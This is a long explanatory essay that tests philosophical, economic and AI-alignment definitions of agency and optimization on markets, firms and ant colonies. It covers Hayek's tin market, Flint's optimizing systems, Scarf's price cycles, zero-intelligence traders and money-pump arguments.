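# Are markets, firms and insect colonies agents? Testing definitions of collective agency

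## What is a collective agent, and why test definitions on markets, firms and ant colonies?

A collective agent is a group that itself meets a definition of agency, separately from its members. People often talk about groups as agents, as when they say that a company pursues a strategy or a country wants a treaty. Whether these descriptions are ever literally true depends on what an agent is. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists have given different answers, mostly while thinking of a single mind or machine. Markets, firms and ant colonies are harder cases because they achieve ordered results although no member plans the whole.

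The best-known example is the tin market in the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek supposed that a new use for tin had appeared somewhere in the world, or that a source of supply had disappeared. Either change makes tin scarcer and more expensive, so people who can manage with less use less. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer too, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to everything that contains tin. Tens of thousands of people respond appropriately to the shortage without an order from anyone. Hayek thought that "perhaps a handful" of them would know the cause, and that the rest would not need to.

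Hayek added that a single mind with all the information might have arrived at the same solution. The case is puzzling because the tin trade behaves, in this respect, as though somebody were in charge, although nobody is. One could conclude that the market is itself an agent, or that only the traders are agents and "the market" is a name for what they bring about together.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose goals differ from those of the systems inside them. Anyone checking for such agents needs a definition of collective agency that gives sensible results on existing groups.

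### How prices, orders and scent trails coordinate

Markets coordinate people mainly through prices. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and statistics would not get that fact to a central planner in time. Prices spare people from collecting such facts. A manufacturer needs to learn only how much harder tin has become to get, compared with other materials. Hayek likened this to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He did not think the resulting adjustments were ever perfect, and he noted that the mechanism works less well as prices become more rigid.

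Inside a firm, authority largely replaces prices. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) wrote that a worker who moves from one department to another does so because of an order, not a change in relative prices. The employment contract allows this because the worker agrees to obey directions within certain limits. Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly, since someone has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm therefore tends to grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or organizing it in another firm.

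Firms and bureaucracies have managers, so they are only partly leaderless. But managers' orders cover a small part of what happens in a large organization, and much of the rest runs on routines that a clerk can follow without asking anyone. *Organizations and Markets* (Simon, 1991) describes another mechanism besides authority, identification, by which employees come to treat the organization's aims as their own. Simon also held that large government bodies are often highly effective, although the profit motive affects them only indirectly. A definition of agency that assumed every organization pursues profit would not cover a tax office.

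Firms are also nested inside markets. The Conversable Economist's *some ruminations from mars on organizations and informal jobs* (2020) reprints a thought experiment from Simon's article, in which a visitor from Mars looks at the Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green over any developed economy, because most people there are employees. So the members of a market are often firms, and if firms are agents, a market is made up of agents, some of which are themselves collective.

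An ant colony has no prices or bosses. The biologist Deborah Gordon explains in the World Economic Forum's *Two lessons from ant colony organization* that queens lay eggs and have no authority over other ants. An ant decides what to do next from its recent contacts. It uses its antennae to smell whether another ant is a nestmate and what task that ant has been doing. Desert harvester ants lose water while they forage and get water from the seeds they bring home, so an ant that returns without seeds has lost water and not replaced it. A forager stays in the nest until it has met enough ants that have found food. The number of foragers thus follows the supply of food without any ant measuring it.

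Insects also coordinate without meeting, by leaving traces in their environment, such as scent trails. Coordination through such traces is called stigmergy, a term the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a nest. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) describes a process in which a piece of work leaves a trace that stimulates further work by the same individual or another.

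*A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes an experiment on a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages. The finished shape of each stage is the stimulus for the next. After the third stage, a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel. The wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. A hole in mud stimulates the wasp to start a funnel, and it evidently had no plan of the finished nest to compare with the damaged one. In a termite colony, the trace left by one worker may stimulate a different worker, so the same mechanism can coordinate many workers that never consult one another.

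Results of this kind are the usual examples of emergence, in which a whole has properties that its members lack individually. Biologists long disagreed about how to interpret it. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler held that a colony is an organism at its own level, which he admitted he could not yet explain. The French biologist Etienne Rabaud replied, in effect, that each insect works as if it were alone and that the collective work is merely the sum of what individuals do. Theraulaz and Bonabeau present stigmergy as a way to resolve the disagreement, since it treats the colony's order as real and explains it by interactions among individuals.

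Emergence alone does not make something an agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives both superconductivity and the bridges that ants build as examples of emergence, but nobody considers a superconductor an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly argues that interaction among the members of a multicellular collective is not enough to make the collective a higher-level agent. Definitions of collective agency differ over what else is required.

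### Agency, intelligence, consciousness and moral status

In a very broad sense, an agent is anything that has effects, such as a bleaching agent in chemistry. Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly, for something that can act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also distinguishes shared agency from collective agency, where people act as a group under principles or procedures that constitute the group. Two people who carry a piece of furniture together share agency, but they need not form a third agent.

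Intelligence is different from agency. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats the emergence of new capabilities in a group separately from the emergence of new goals. A group can gain abilities that none of its members have and still have no goal of its own, which is one natural reading of the tin market. A group can also have a goal but be bad at reaching it, which is true of many committees.

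Whether an agent must be conscious is more contentious. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde write in *Defining Agency* (2009) that cognitive scientists took up the word "agency" partly to discuss behaviour without endless argument over terms like "mind" and "conscious being". The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objects, as summarized by Fourie in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), that beliefs and intentions literally reside only in a conscious mind, so a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, by analogy or by legal decree. If Velasquez is right, a firm could pass every test in the chapters that follow and still not be an agent in his sense. Evidence about how firms behave will not resolve this objection, because he disputes the definitions themselves. Moving the debate to consciousness would not remove the hard cases either, since *We Built a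 Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists thermostats, bacteria and corporations as awkward cases for theories of consciousness too.

Moral and legal standing are also distinct from agency. Fourie points out that a newborn child has rights but cannot make a contract. A corporation owns property, makes contracts and sues in its own name, but philosophers still dispute whether it can bear moral responsibility. Even if a colony or a firm is an agent, it does not follow that anyone owes it moral consideration.

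### Five kinds of definition

One family of definitions comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. An expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected utility of an act $A$ is $EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$, where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the chooser does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

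The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximizer takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The maximizer therefore leaves it, because the choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their ranking.

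None of this requires the chooser to do arithmetic. As the online entry *utility function* explains, behaviour can fit a utility function that the agent does not represent anywhere, which is why economists and others can ask whether a market maximizes something. More than one function may fit the same behaviour.

The later chapters test five kinds of definition:

- The AI alignment researcher Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, looks for movement to target states: an optimizing system moves from many starting states to a small target set despite disturbance.
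- Decision theorists look for consistent choice, which in the strict version means maximizing expected utility and in a weaker one means never falling for a money pump, a series of trades, each of which the chooser accepts, that leaves it with strictly less.
- Barandiaran and colleagues require a bounded system that marks itself off from its surroundings, is a source of its own activity, and regulates that activity by norms of its own.
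- The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit look for group attitudes, which in List's version, as Fourie reports it, are states that represent how things are and states that encode how the group would like them to be, together with a capacity to act on both.
- Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, go by predictive success, much as the philosopher Daniel Dennett does for individuals, and count a group as an agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does.

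### How a case tests a definition

The simplest way a definition of agency can fail is by including too much. A widely used artificial intelligence textbook, quoted by Barandiaran and colleagues, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) uses the thermostat to argue that behaviour alone cannot be the criterion, because the device only reacts and has no inner process for weighing alternatives.

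Some definitions count even a bottle cap as an optimizer. Daniel Filan, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, discusses definitions on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be with the system absent or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap meets this condition because the water would spill without it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) concludes that whether something is an optimizer depends on whether it internally searches for good options, not on what it achieves. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one example. It would also make the tin market very hard to classify, since any search there is spread over thousands of people.

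Definitions can also leave out too much. Filan adapts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about people who could not have done otherwise to produce real optimizers that the same definitions miss. Competitive markets contain similar cases. Suppose that if a town's bakery closed, a rival would open at once and sell the same bread. The bakery therefore doesn't improve the town's bread supply, but it is plainly trying to sell bread. The usual philosophical theory, which explains action by beliefs, desires and intentions, can also exclude simple organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson restricted such attitudes to beings with language, which leaves out every ant. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that intention-based definitions cannot establish the agency of groups and human-machine systems, whereas the approach of Barandiaran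 and colleagues can.

Sometimes we can't tell whether a system is an agent because it is unclear what the system is. In an example from Barandiaran and colleagues, an observer may call a table, pen, lamp and computer a "workplace", but nothing in those objects binds them into one thing. It is also unclear whether the tin market includes the people who trade in tin's substitutes. Coase mentions weavers in the Lancashire cotton industry who could rent power and shop-room and get looms and yarn on credit, and it is not obvious whether such a weaver is part of a firm or a customer of one. The level at which to look for agency can be uncertain too. An ant colony might be an agent made of agents, or only the individual ants might be agents. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) suggests that looking for an agent at all may obscure systems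 in which goal-directedness is distributed among loosely coupled parts.

Comparing markets, firms and ant colonies is useful because they differ in identifiable ways. Buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones, and nobody directs them. Employees also have private interests, but firms have managers and written records. Worker ants have neither, and their evolutionary interests largely coincide. If a definition counts the colony as an agent but not the market, these shared interests are a likely reason. If it counts the firm but not the colony, the managers and written records may explain why.

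However, a surprising verdict does not necessarily refute a definition. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, considers the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers gave it up because of cases in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. Weatherson argues that they may have been too quick, because an intuition deserves less trust when respecting it would mean replacing a simple, systematic and largely successful theory with a complicated and idiosyncratic one. By that reasoning, someone with a good enough definition could accept that the tin market is an agent and try to explain why it does not seem to be one.

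The definition deserves this treatment only if it helps us make predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as maximizing a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Describing a market or a rock that way can't be shown wrong, because no predictions follow from it.

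## Do markets, firms and colonies steer towards a goal?

A useful definition of agency has to be testable. One test is to interfere with a system and see whether it still reaches the same result. Writers on AI safety have also proposed looking at how improbable the result is, or at how the system works inside. These tests often lead to different conclusions, most of all about markets.

### Three definitions of an optimizer

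In *The ground of optimization*, Flint describes an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of target states from any state in a larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction. The system must keep heading for the same targets when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the later steps still lead to the same answer. A satellite fails this test because a push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return. A bottle cap also fails because it doesn't bring back a water molecule that has escaped.

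Flint grades optimizing systems on three scales:

- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system without changing where it is heading, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb.
- Duality is how far one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, and a tree isn't dualistic at all.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it just as good at getting there. Editing a few memory registers could make the robot take the vase somewhere else. To change the shape of a tree's leaves, one would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

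The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a measure based on improbability. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process achieved, and compares that number with all the possible outcomes. Optimization power, measured in bits, is

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}$$

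Where outcomes can't be counted, a probability measure replaces the count. In *Optimization* (2008), a slightly earlier essay, Yudkowsky says that hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

Yudkowsky would infer the ranking from the system's past behaviour, and would keep the inference only if it improves predictions enough to justify the added complexity. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to land heads doesn't improve our predictions. Attributing a goal is useful when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final result. For example, someone playing chess against the computer Deep Blue would find it much easier to predict that it would win than to predict its moves.

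In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) instead define an optimizer by its internal process. It must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, which it must represent explicitly. On this view, most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything, because they only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

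### Firms and ant colonies

Flint's closest example to a firm is a construction crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint for a house, and incentives to build it. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the crew puts up new ones the next day. By the same reasoning, an ordinary firm is an optimizing system for many of its everyday targets. A bakery usually has bread on the shelves by opening time even if a baker is ill or an oven has broken. Firms are also easy to retarget. If someone swaps the blueprint, the same crew builds a different house.

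An ant or termite colony is more like Flint's tree. Termites rebuild a damaged nest, which is the kind of recovery he asks for, but no group of termites directs the work. Giving the colony a different target would require changing how a great many insects respond to what they find. The recovery also has limits, since the solitary wasp that built a useless second funnel on top of its first was relying on the same sort of response to traces. A target doesn't have to be good for the colony either. An ant mill, in which army ants follow one another in a circle until many die, is also an attractor.

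Firms and colonies both pass Flint's test, but the test is not very demanding, and a system can pass it while still being far from an agent. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also passes, which Flint accepts because he treats optimization as a matter of degree. A reader's review appended to *The ground of optimization* objects that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer says an agent can steer many different environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, runaway global warming counts as optimizing for heat.

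Yudkowsky's measure gives high scores to both groups, at least if the ranking is a natural one, because very few arrangements of mud are termite nests and very few arrangements of bricks are houses. But the ranking is harder to find for a whole firm than for one building project, because owners, managers and employees would rank the firm's possible futures differently. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. This is a problem for firms because a rich company may get an improbable result merely by spending more than anyone else. *Optimization* suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, which would measure efficiency instead.

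By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a firm is an optimizer for some decisions but not others. Suppose a planning department lists twenty possible factory sites, estimates the profit from each, and recommends the best. The department is searching against an objective written down in a spreadsheet. A clerk who processes claims by following a routine isn't searching for anything. An ant colony mostly doesn't meet the definition, since neither the ants nor their scent trails represent an objective such as the number of surviving offspring. A colony choosing between nest sites is the least clear case, because it does in some sense compare options.

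### Do prices return to equilibrium?

For markets, economists have a mathematical model of disturbance and recovery, so it's possible to be more exact. Suppose there are $n$ goods with prices $p = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$. The excess demand for good $i$, written $z_i(p)$, is the amount people want at those prices minus the amount available. In equilibrium every $z_i$ is zero. The standard story, which goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, has an imaginary auctioneer who calls out prices, raises those of goods in excess demand, lowers those of goods in excess supply, and lets nobody trade until the prices settle. In the simplest version,

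$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = z_i(p)$$

Two facts about $z$ hold very generally. Doubling every price leaves $z$ unchanged, because people's incomes double too. The total value of excess demand is also always zero, $\sum_i p_i z_i(p) = 0$, because what people want to acquire is worth as much as what they offer in exchange. This is Walras's law. It implies that $\sum_i p_i^2$ stays constant as prices move, which fixes the overall price level.

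Whether prices reach equilibrium depends on how goods are related. Two goods are gross substitutes if a rise in the price of one increases demand for the other, as you would expect with tin and aluminium. Kenneth Arrow, H. D. Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1959 that if all goods are gross substitutes, prices converge to equilibrium from any positive starting prices.

Suppose tin is the most overpriced good, at 50% above its equilibrium price. If all prices were 50% too high, demand for tin would match supply, since only relative prices matter. But the other goods are overpriced by less, so they draw buyers away from tin. Supply of tin therefore exceeds demand, and its price falls. By the same argument in reverse, the price of the most underpriced good rises. The gap between the two extremes keeps closing until nothing is mispriced.

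This kind of market is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. The basin of attraction contains all positive prices, the target is the equilibrium, and prices return to it after a disturbance. The market also satisfies Yudkowsky's condition for talking about goals, since an observer can predict where prices will end up without knowing how they will get there.

Flint's definition is difficult to apply to Hayek's tin market because it requires the target to stay the same. When a source of tin disappears, the equilibrium moves, and prices go to a new level instead of returning to the old one. One could define the target more broadly, as any state in which all markets clear, whatever the prices. That seems legitimate to me, but it is an odd goal, because no trader cares whether all markets clear.

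A more serious problem is that some markets never settle at all. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, describes an economy with three people and three goods. The first person owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. The second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. In each case the two goods are useful only together, like left and right shoes, so they are not substitutes. The excess demand for good 1 is

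$$z_1 = \frac{p_3}{p_3 + p_1} - \frac{p_2}{p_1 + p_2}$$

The first term is what the owner of good 3 buys, and the second is what the owner of good 1 offers for sale. Rotating the goods' numbers gives the formulas for the other goods.

Equilibrium requires all three prices to be equal. Scarf shows that when prices move according to these formulas, their product $p_1 p_2 p_3$ and the sum of their squares stay constant. Suppose the prices start at 1.4, 1 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 3, so the only equilibrium they could reach is (1, 1, 1), where the product is 1. But their product stays at 0.28, so they never reach equilibrium and instead move in a loop. While good 1 is expensive, its owner is rich and bids up the price of good 2. The owner of good 2 then becomes rich and bids up the price of good 3, whose owner in turn bids up the price of good 1.

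If someone disturbs these prices, they generally move to a different loop and stay on it, much as a satellite moves to a new orbit. So Scarf's first economy isn't an optimizing system. His later examples, which have less extreme preferences, produce limit cycles, which are loops that attract nearby prices. Flint explicitly allows a limit cycle to be a target set, so these economies could pass his test even though their prices never settle. (He also gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which is hard to reconcile with his verdict that a satellite isn't an optimizing system.) Yudkowsky is stricter about a related case. In *Optimization*, he says that a process that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is not optimizing as it cycles through them, unless the states along the way are themselves valuable.

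Prices can cycle even without the imaginary auctioneer. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports a test of Scarf's model in a laboratory market where people traded at whatever prices they agreed on. Average prices converged when the model predicted convergence, and orbited in the predicted direction when it predicted orbits. But Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that an equilibrium can be unstable under one rule of price adjustment and stable under another, so stability depends on the rule as well as on what people want and own.

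Scarf thought instability was relatively common among markets of the kind he modelled, but he allowed that such strong complementarities might not occur in reality. He lists a few special cases in which prices always settle, such as an economy with only one consumer. Prices would therefore also settle in a market that behaved like a single "representative agent".

Prices can fail to converge to equilibrium even when everyone maximizes utility perfectly, as in Scarf's economy. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu generalized this point in the early 1970s. In Debreu's version, any continuous function $z$ that depends only on relative prices and satisfies Walras's law is the excess demand of some economy, as long as no relative price gets too close to zero. That economy has as many consumers as goods, and each consumer maximizes a well-behaved utility function. So, within those limits,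 prices could follow almost any smooth pattern, including loops and spirals away from equilibrium, in some economy of fully rational people.

The theorem concerns what is possible, and the economies it constructs may need unusual tastes and holdings. But it does show that a market isn't necessarily optimizing just because every trader in it is. A particular market may still be an optimizing system, which can only be determined by examining its goods, traders and rules.

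### Can random bidders run an efficient market?

The opposite inference also fails, or nearly does. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) recounts how this came to light. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computerized trading, Sunder designed a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Twelve students, half buyers and half sellers, traded an unnamed good in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid and an asking price meet. Each student knew only their own costs or values. Prices quickly settled near the \$82 to \$86 range that theory predicted.

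The students then wrote programs to trade for them and wanted Sunder to enter one as well. He and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and \$200, and buyers bid a random amount between zero and the value of the good to them. The programs had no memory and did not learn or try to maximize anything. Twelve copies of this program achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, practically the same as the students. Sunder and Gode assumed their software was faulty and spent months debugging it, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

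Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. They compared random traders that could not make losing trades with random traders that could. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that the comparison covered five patterns of supply and demand. Markets were less efficient when traders could make losing trades, and prices in those markets did not converge.

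*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example that helps to explain why random bids can work so well. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers can each supply one at a cost of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is highest, at 15, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. A rule against losing trades doesn't guarantee this outcome. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down the list, nobody loses, but the total gain is only 5.

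The auction makes good pairings more likely because the highest bid and the lowest asking price take priority. A buyer who values the good at 10 draws bids from a wider range than one who values it at 4, and so tends to bid more and trade sooner. Sellers with low costs likewise tend to ask for less and trade sooner. As these traders finish and leave, the range of possible prices narrows, and the last trade is likely to be near the equilibrium price.

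One can calculate Yudkowsky's measure for this example. There are 1,546 ways to match some, all or none of the five buyers with sellers, and just 6 of them yield a gain of 15. If all the matchings are equally likely by chance, a market that finds one of the 6 has exerted about 8 bits of optimization power. But if the baseline is a double auction among random bidders who avoid losses, near-perfect efficiency is ordinary, and a market full of clever people scores only about one bit. The score therefore depends on how much of the market's mechanism the baseline includes.

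Critics have challenged both the result and its interpretation. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat deny that the prices converge. The range of prices narrows within each trading period but widens again when the next one begins. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for the random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a simple program that learned from past bids and trades.

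Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that the no-loss rule, which Gode and Sunder described as a budget constraint, is a rule of the market. A market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because that value is private. They write that enforcing such a rule would require interrogating buyers and confiscating their spare cash. They conclude that the rule is a minimal form of individual rationality, in which a trader never accepts a trade that makes her worse off. I find this convincing, and Tubaro likewise argues that the "zero-intelligence" traders have more than zero intelligence.

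Another criticism concerns the simulated auction, in which each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, so traders kept drawing new random prices. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication in which the result depended crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading procedure. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency without this repeated drawing. Learning then helps a great deal, whereas in the original set-up it is slightly harmful on balance.

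The optimizing required both the auction's rules and the traders. Efficiency fell when traders no longer refused to make losses, and also when the auction's procedure changed. Sunder notes that if someone allocates the goods by decree instead, the gains can be arbitrarily low or even negative. The traders don't need any idea of the best overall allocation. They supply information about what each unit is worth to them, and the auction sorts their bids.

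### Is there a part that does the optimizing?

Flint would be suspicious of the question. He asks which part of a growing tree does the optimizing, and finds no good answer. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it does not drive the growth of an individual tree. DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has its own copy, and DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the tree's supply of water and energy. The tree as a whole grows towards its full size, and can do so again after someone cuts through its trunk.

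Flint treats a puzzle of Filan's in the same way. A person trying to make money would fail without a liver, so some definitions would seem to count the liver as an optimizer of the person's bank balance. In his view, the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. Asking whether the liver is "the part that is doing the optimization" is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He recommends dropping the concept of an optimizer here and asking only about the whole system.

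Yudkowsky made a similar concession when a reader of *Optimization* pointed out that the quality of a car depends on the society around its builder. He replied that this is one reason he writes "optimization process" and not "optimizer", and that producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science.

This answer partly suits markets. Removing either the auction or the traders can ruin the result, so there is no reason to single out one of them as the real optimizer. But Flint gives up too early on separating their contributions, because an experimenter can replace one part of a market, leave the rest alone, and measure the difference. In Gode and Sunder's auction, replacing people with random bidders barely changed efficiency but made prices about five times as variable, so the people's intelligence mainly made prices more stable. The same method could be applied to the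 liver.

Unlike the liver, which has no aims regarding the bank balance, traders have aims of their own, and these conflict. Sellers would welcome an outcome with higher prices and smaller total gains if they got a larger share. Looking only at the whole market hides this conflict, which matters to anyone asking whose goal the market serves.

A 2011 LessWrong discussion, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, got stuck on some of these issues. The opening post assumed that human intelligence and evolution are optimization processes, and asked whether markets are a third kind or only a way of organizing human intelligence. It added that one optimization process can use another, so perhaps the right condition is that a process could work without the other. The market in Gode and Sunder's experiment comes close to meeting that condition because it worked with hardly any intelligence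 in it, although the traders still had to avoid losses.

One commenter rejected the condition, arguing that a market needs participants with preferences, but thought that markets qualify because they produce highly non-random results. The commenter cited theorems as showing that ideal traders reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Those theorems show that an equilibrium has this property, but not that the market reaches equilibrium, and in Scarf's economy it never does.

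Another commenter found the question strange because markets had been designed to optimize the distribution of resources. Design isn't enough under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since a bottle cap is also designed but doesn't search for anything. A market also fails the definition, because although traders may search for profitable deals, nothing in the double auction represents the total gains from trade or compares possible allocations. It would fail however efficient it was, while a central planner who computed the same allocation would pass.

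One participant in the thread thought that water flowing downhill is an optimization process. Another made the thread's most useful suggestion, which was that water lacks "retargetability". Changing the environment can send evolution in a new direction, and training can give a rational agent new tastes, but it's hard to see how one could change what counts as downhill. The second participant was willing to reconsider if someone built a table with movable magnets underneath to steer iron balls.

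Markets do fairly well by this standard and by Flint's stricter one, which requires the change to be physically tiny. Changing one digit in a tax schedule can shift the equilibrium prices of tin and everything made from it, without changing the traders or their tastes. But this works only because a tax office collects the money, so the retargeted system includes a bureaucracy as well as a market.

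## Can a market be impossible to exploit without maximizing anything?

A market whose prices never settle may still be hard to exploit. Some writers on rationality consider this more important than stable prices. They argue that if nobody can exploit a chooser, its preferences must be consistent, and that a chooser with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing a utility function. By that argument, competitive markets would be good candidates for agents, since traders usually take easy profits until none are left. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth found a gap in the argument, and markets are his main example.

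### The money-pump argument

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a professor negotiating with a dean in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at \$5,000, B is an associate professorship at \$5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at \$6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs her only a little money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

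She starts with A. She pays the dean \$20 to replace it with C, another \$20 to replace C with B, and another \$20 to replace B with A. She now has her original offer and is \$60 poorer, and the dean can start again. This can't happen to someone who maximizes a utility function, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

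A professor who knew the dean's plan could escape by stopping at C, because she would foresee that taking B would lead her to pay for the last swap. Gustafsson therefore describes a version that works even on people who think ahead. The dean begins by asking for \$20 to go away. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C for A. She knows she would accept C at the end, so the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and she would take B. Her first choice is therefore between B and paying \$20 to keep A. She pays if she prefers A to B by more than \$20, although she could have kept A for free by refusing everything.

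Groups can fall into such cycles even if none of their members do. Suppose a panel of three votes on the contracts by majority. One member ranks them A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The dean could pump money out of this panel as easily as out of the professor.

### A pizza committee with vetoes

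To have a utility function, a chooser must have complete preferences as well as avoid cycles. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists have long had doubts about this requirement. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who put expected utility on a mathematical footing, thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealization.

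Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) illustrates incomplete preferences with a committee that shares a pizza and changes it only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms. The other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Their utilities could be:

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
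| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap a cheese pizza for one with pepperoni, mushroom or both, and will swap a pepperoni or mushroom pizza for one with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, because in each case one member vetoes the swap.

Nobody can money-pump this committee. Each swap it accepts leaves both members at least as well off, so no series of swaps can leave either worse off than at the start, even if they never think ahead.

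Treating pepperoni and mushroom as a tie doesn't give the committee a utility function if the menu also includes a pizza with extra mushrooms. The committee prefers extra mushrooms to ordinary mushrooms, since one member gains and the other doesn't mind. But it still won't swap pepperoni for either mushroom pizza, or either of them for pepperoni. Pepperoni would therefore need the same utility as both mushroom pizzas, even though those two need different utilities. A tie almost works for the original four pizzas, although an indifferent chooser would be willing to swap in either direction. Gustafsson uses a similar test to tell a missing preference from indifference. If two options are tied, a small improvement to one of them settles the choice, but if the chooser can't rank them, the improvement may not settle it.

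Gustafsson nevertheless argues that incomplete preferences are irrational. Suppose someone can't rank an apple and an orange. She could swap her apple for the orange, and then the orange for an apple slightly worse than the first, without acting against a preference. But nothing forces her to make these swaps, so Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which a cautious person pays at the start to avoid the risk of ending up with something even worse.

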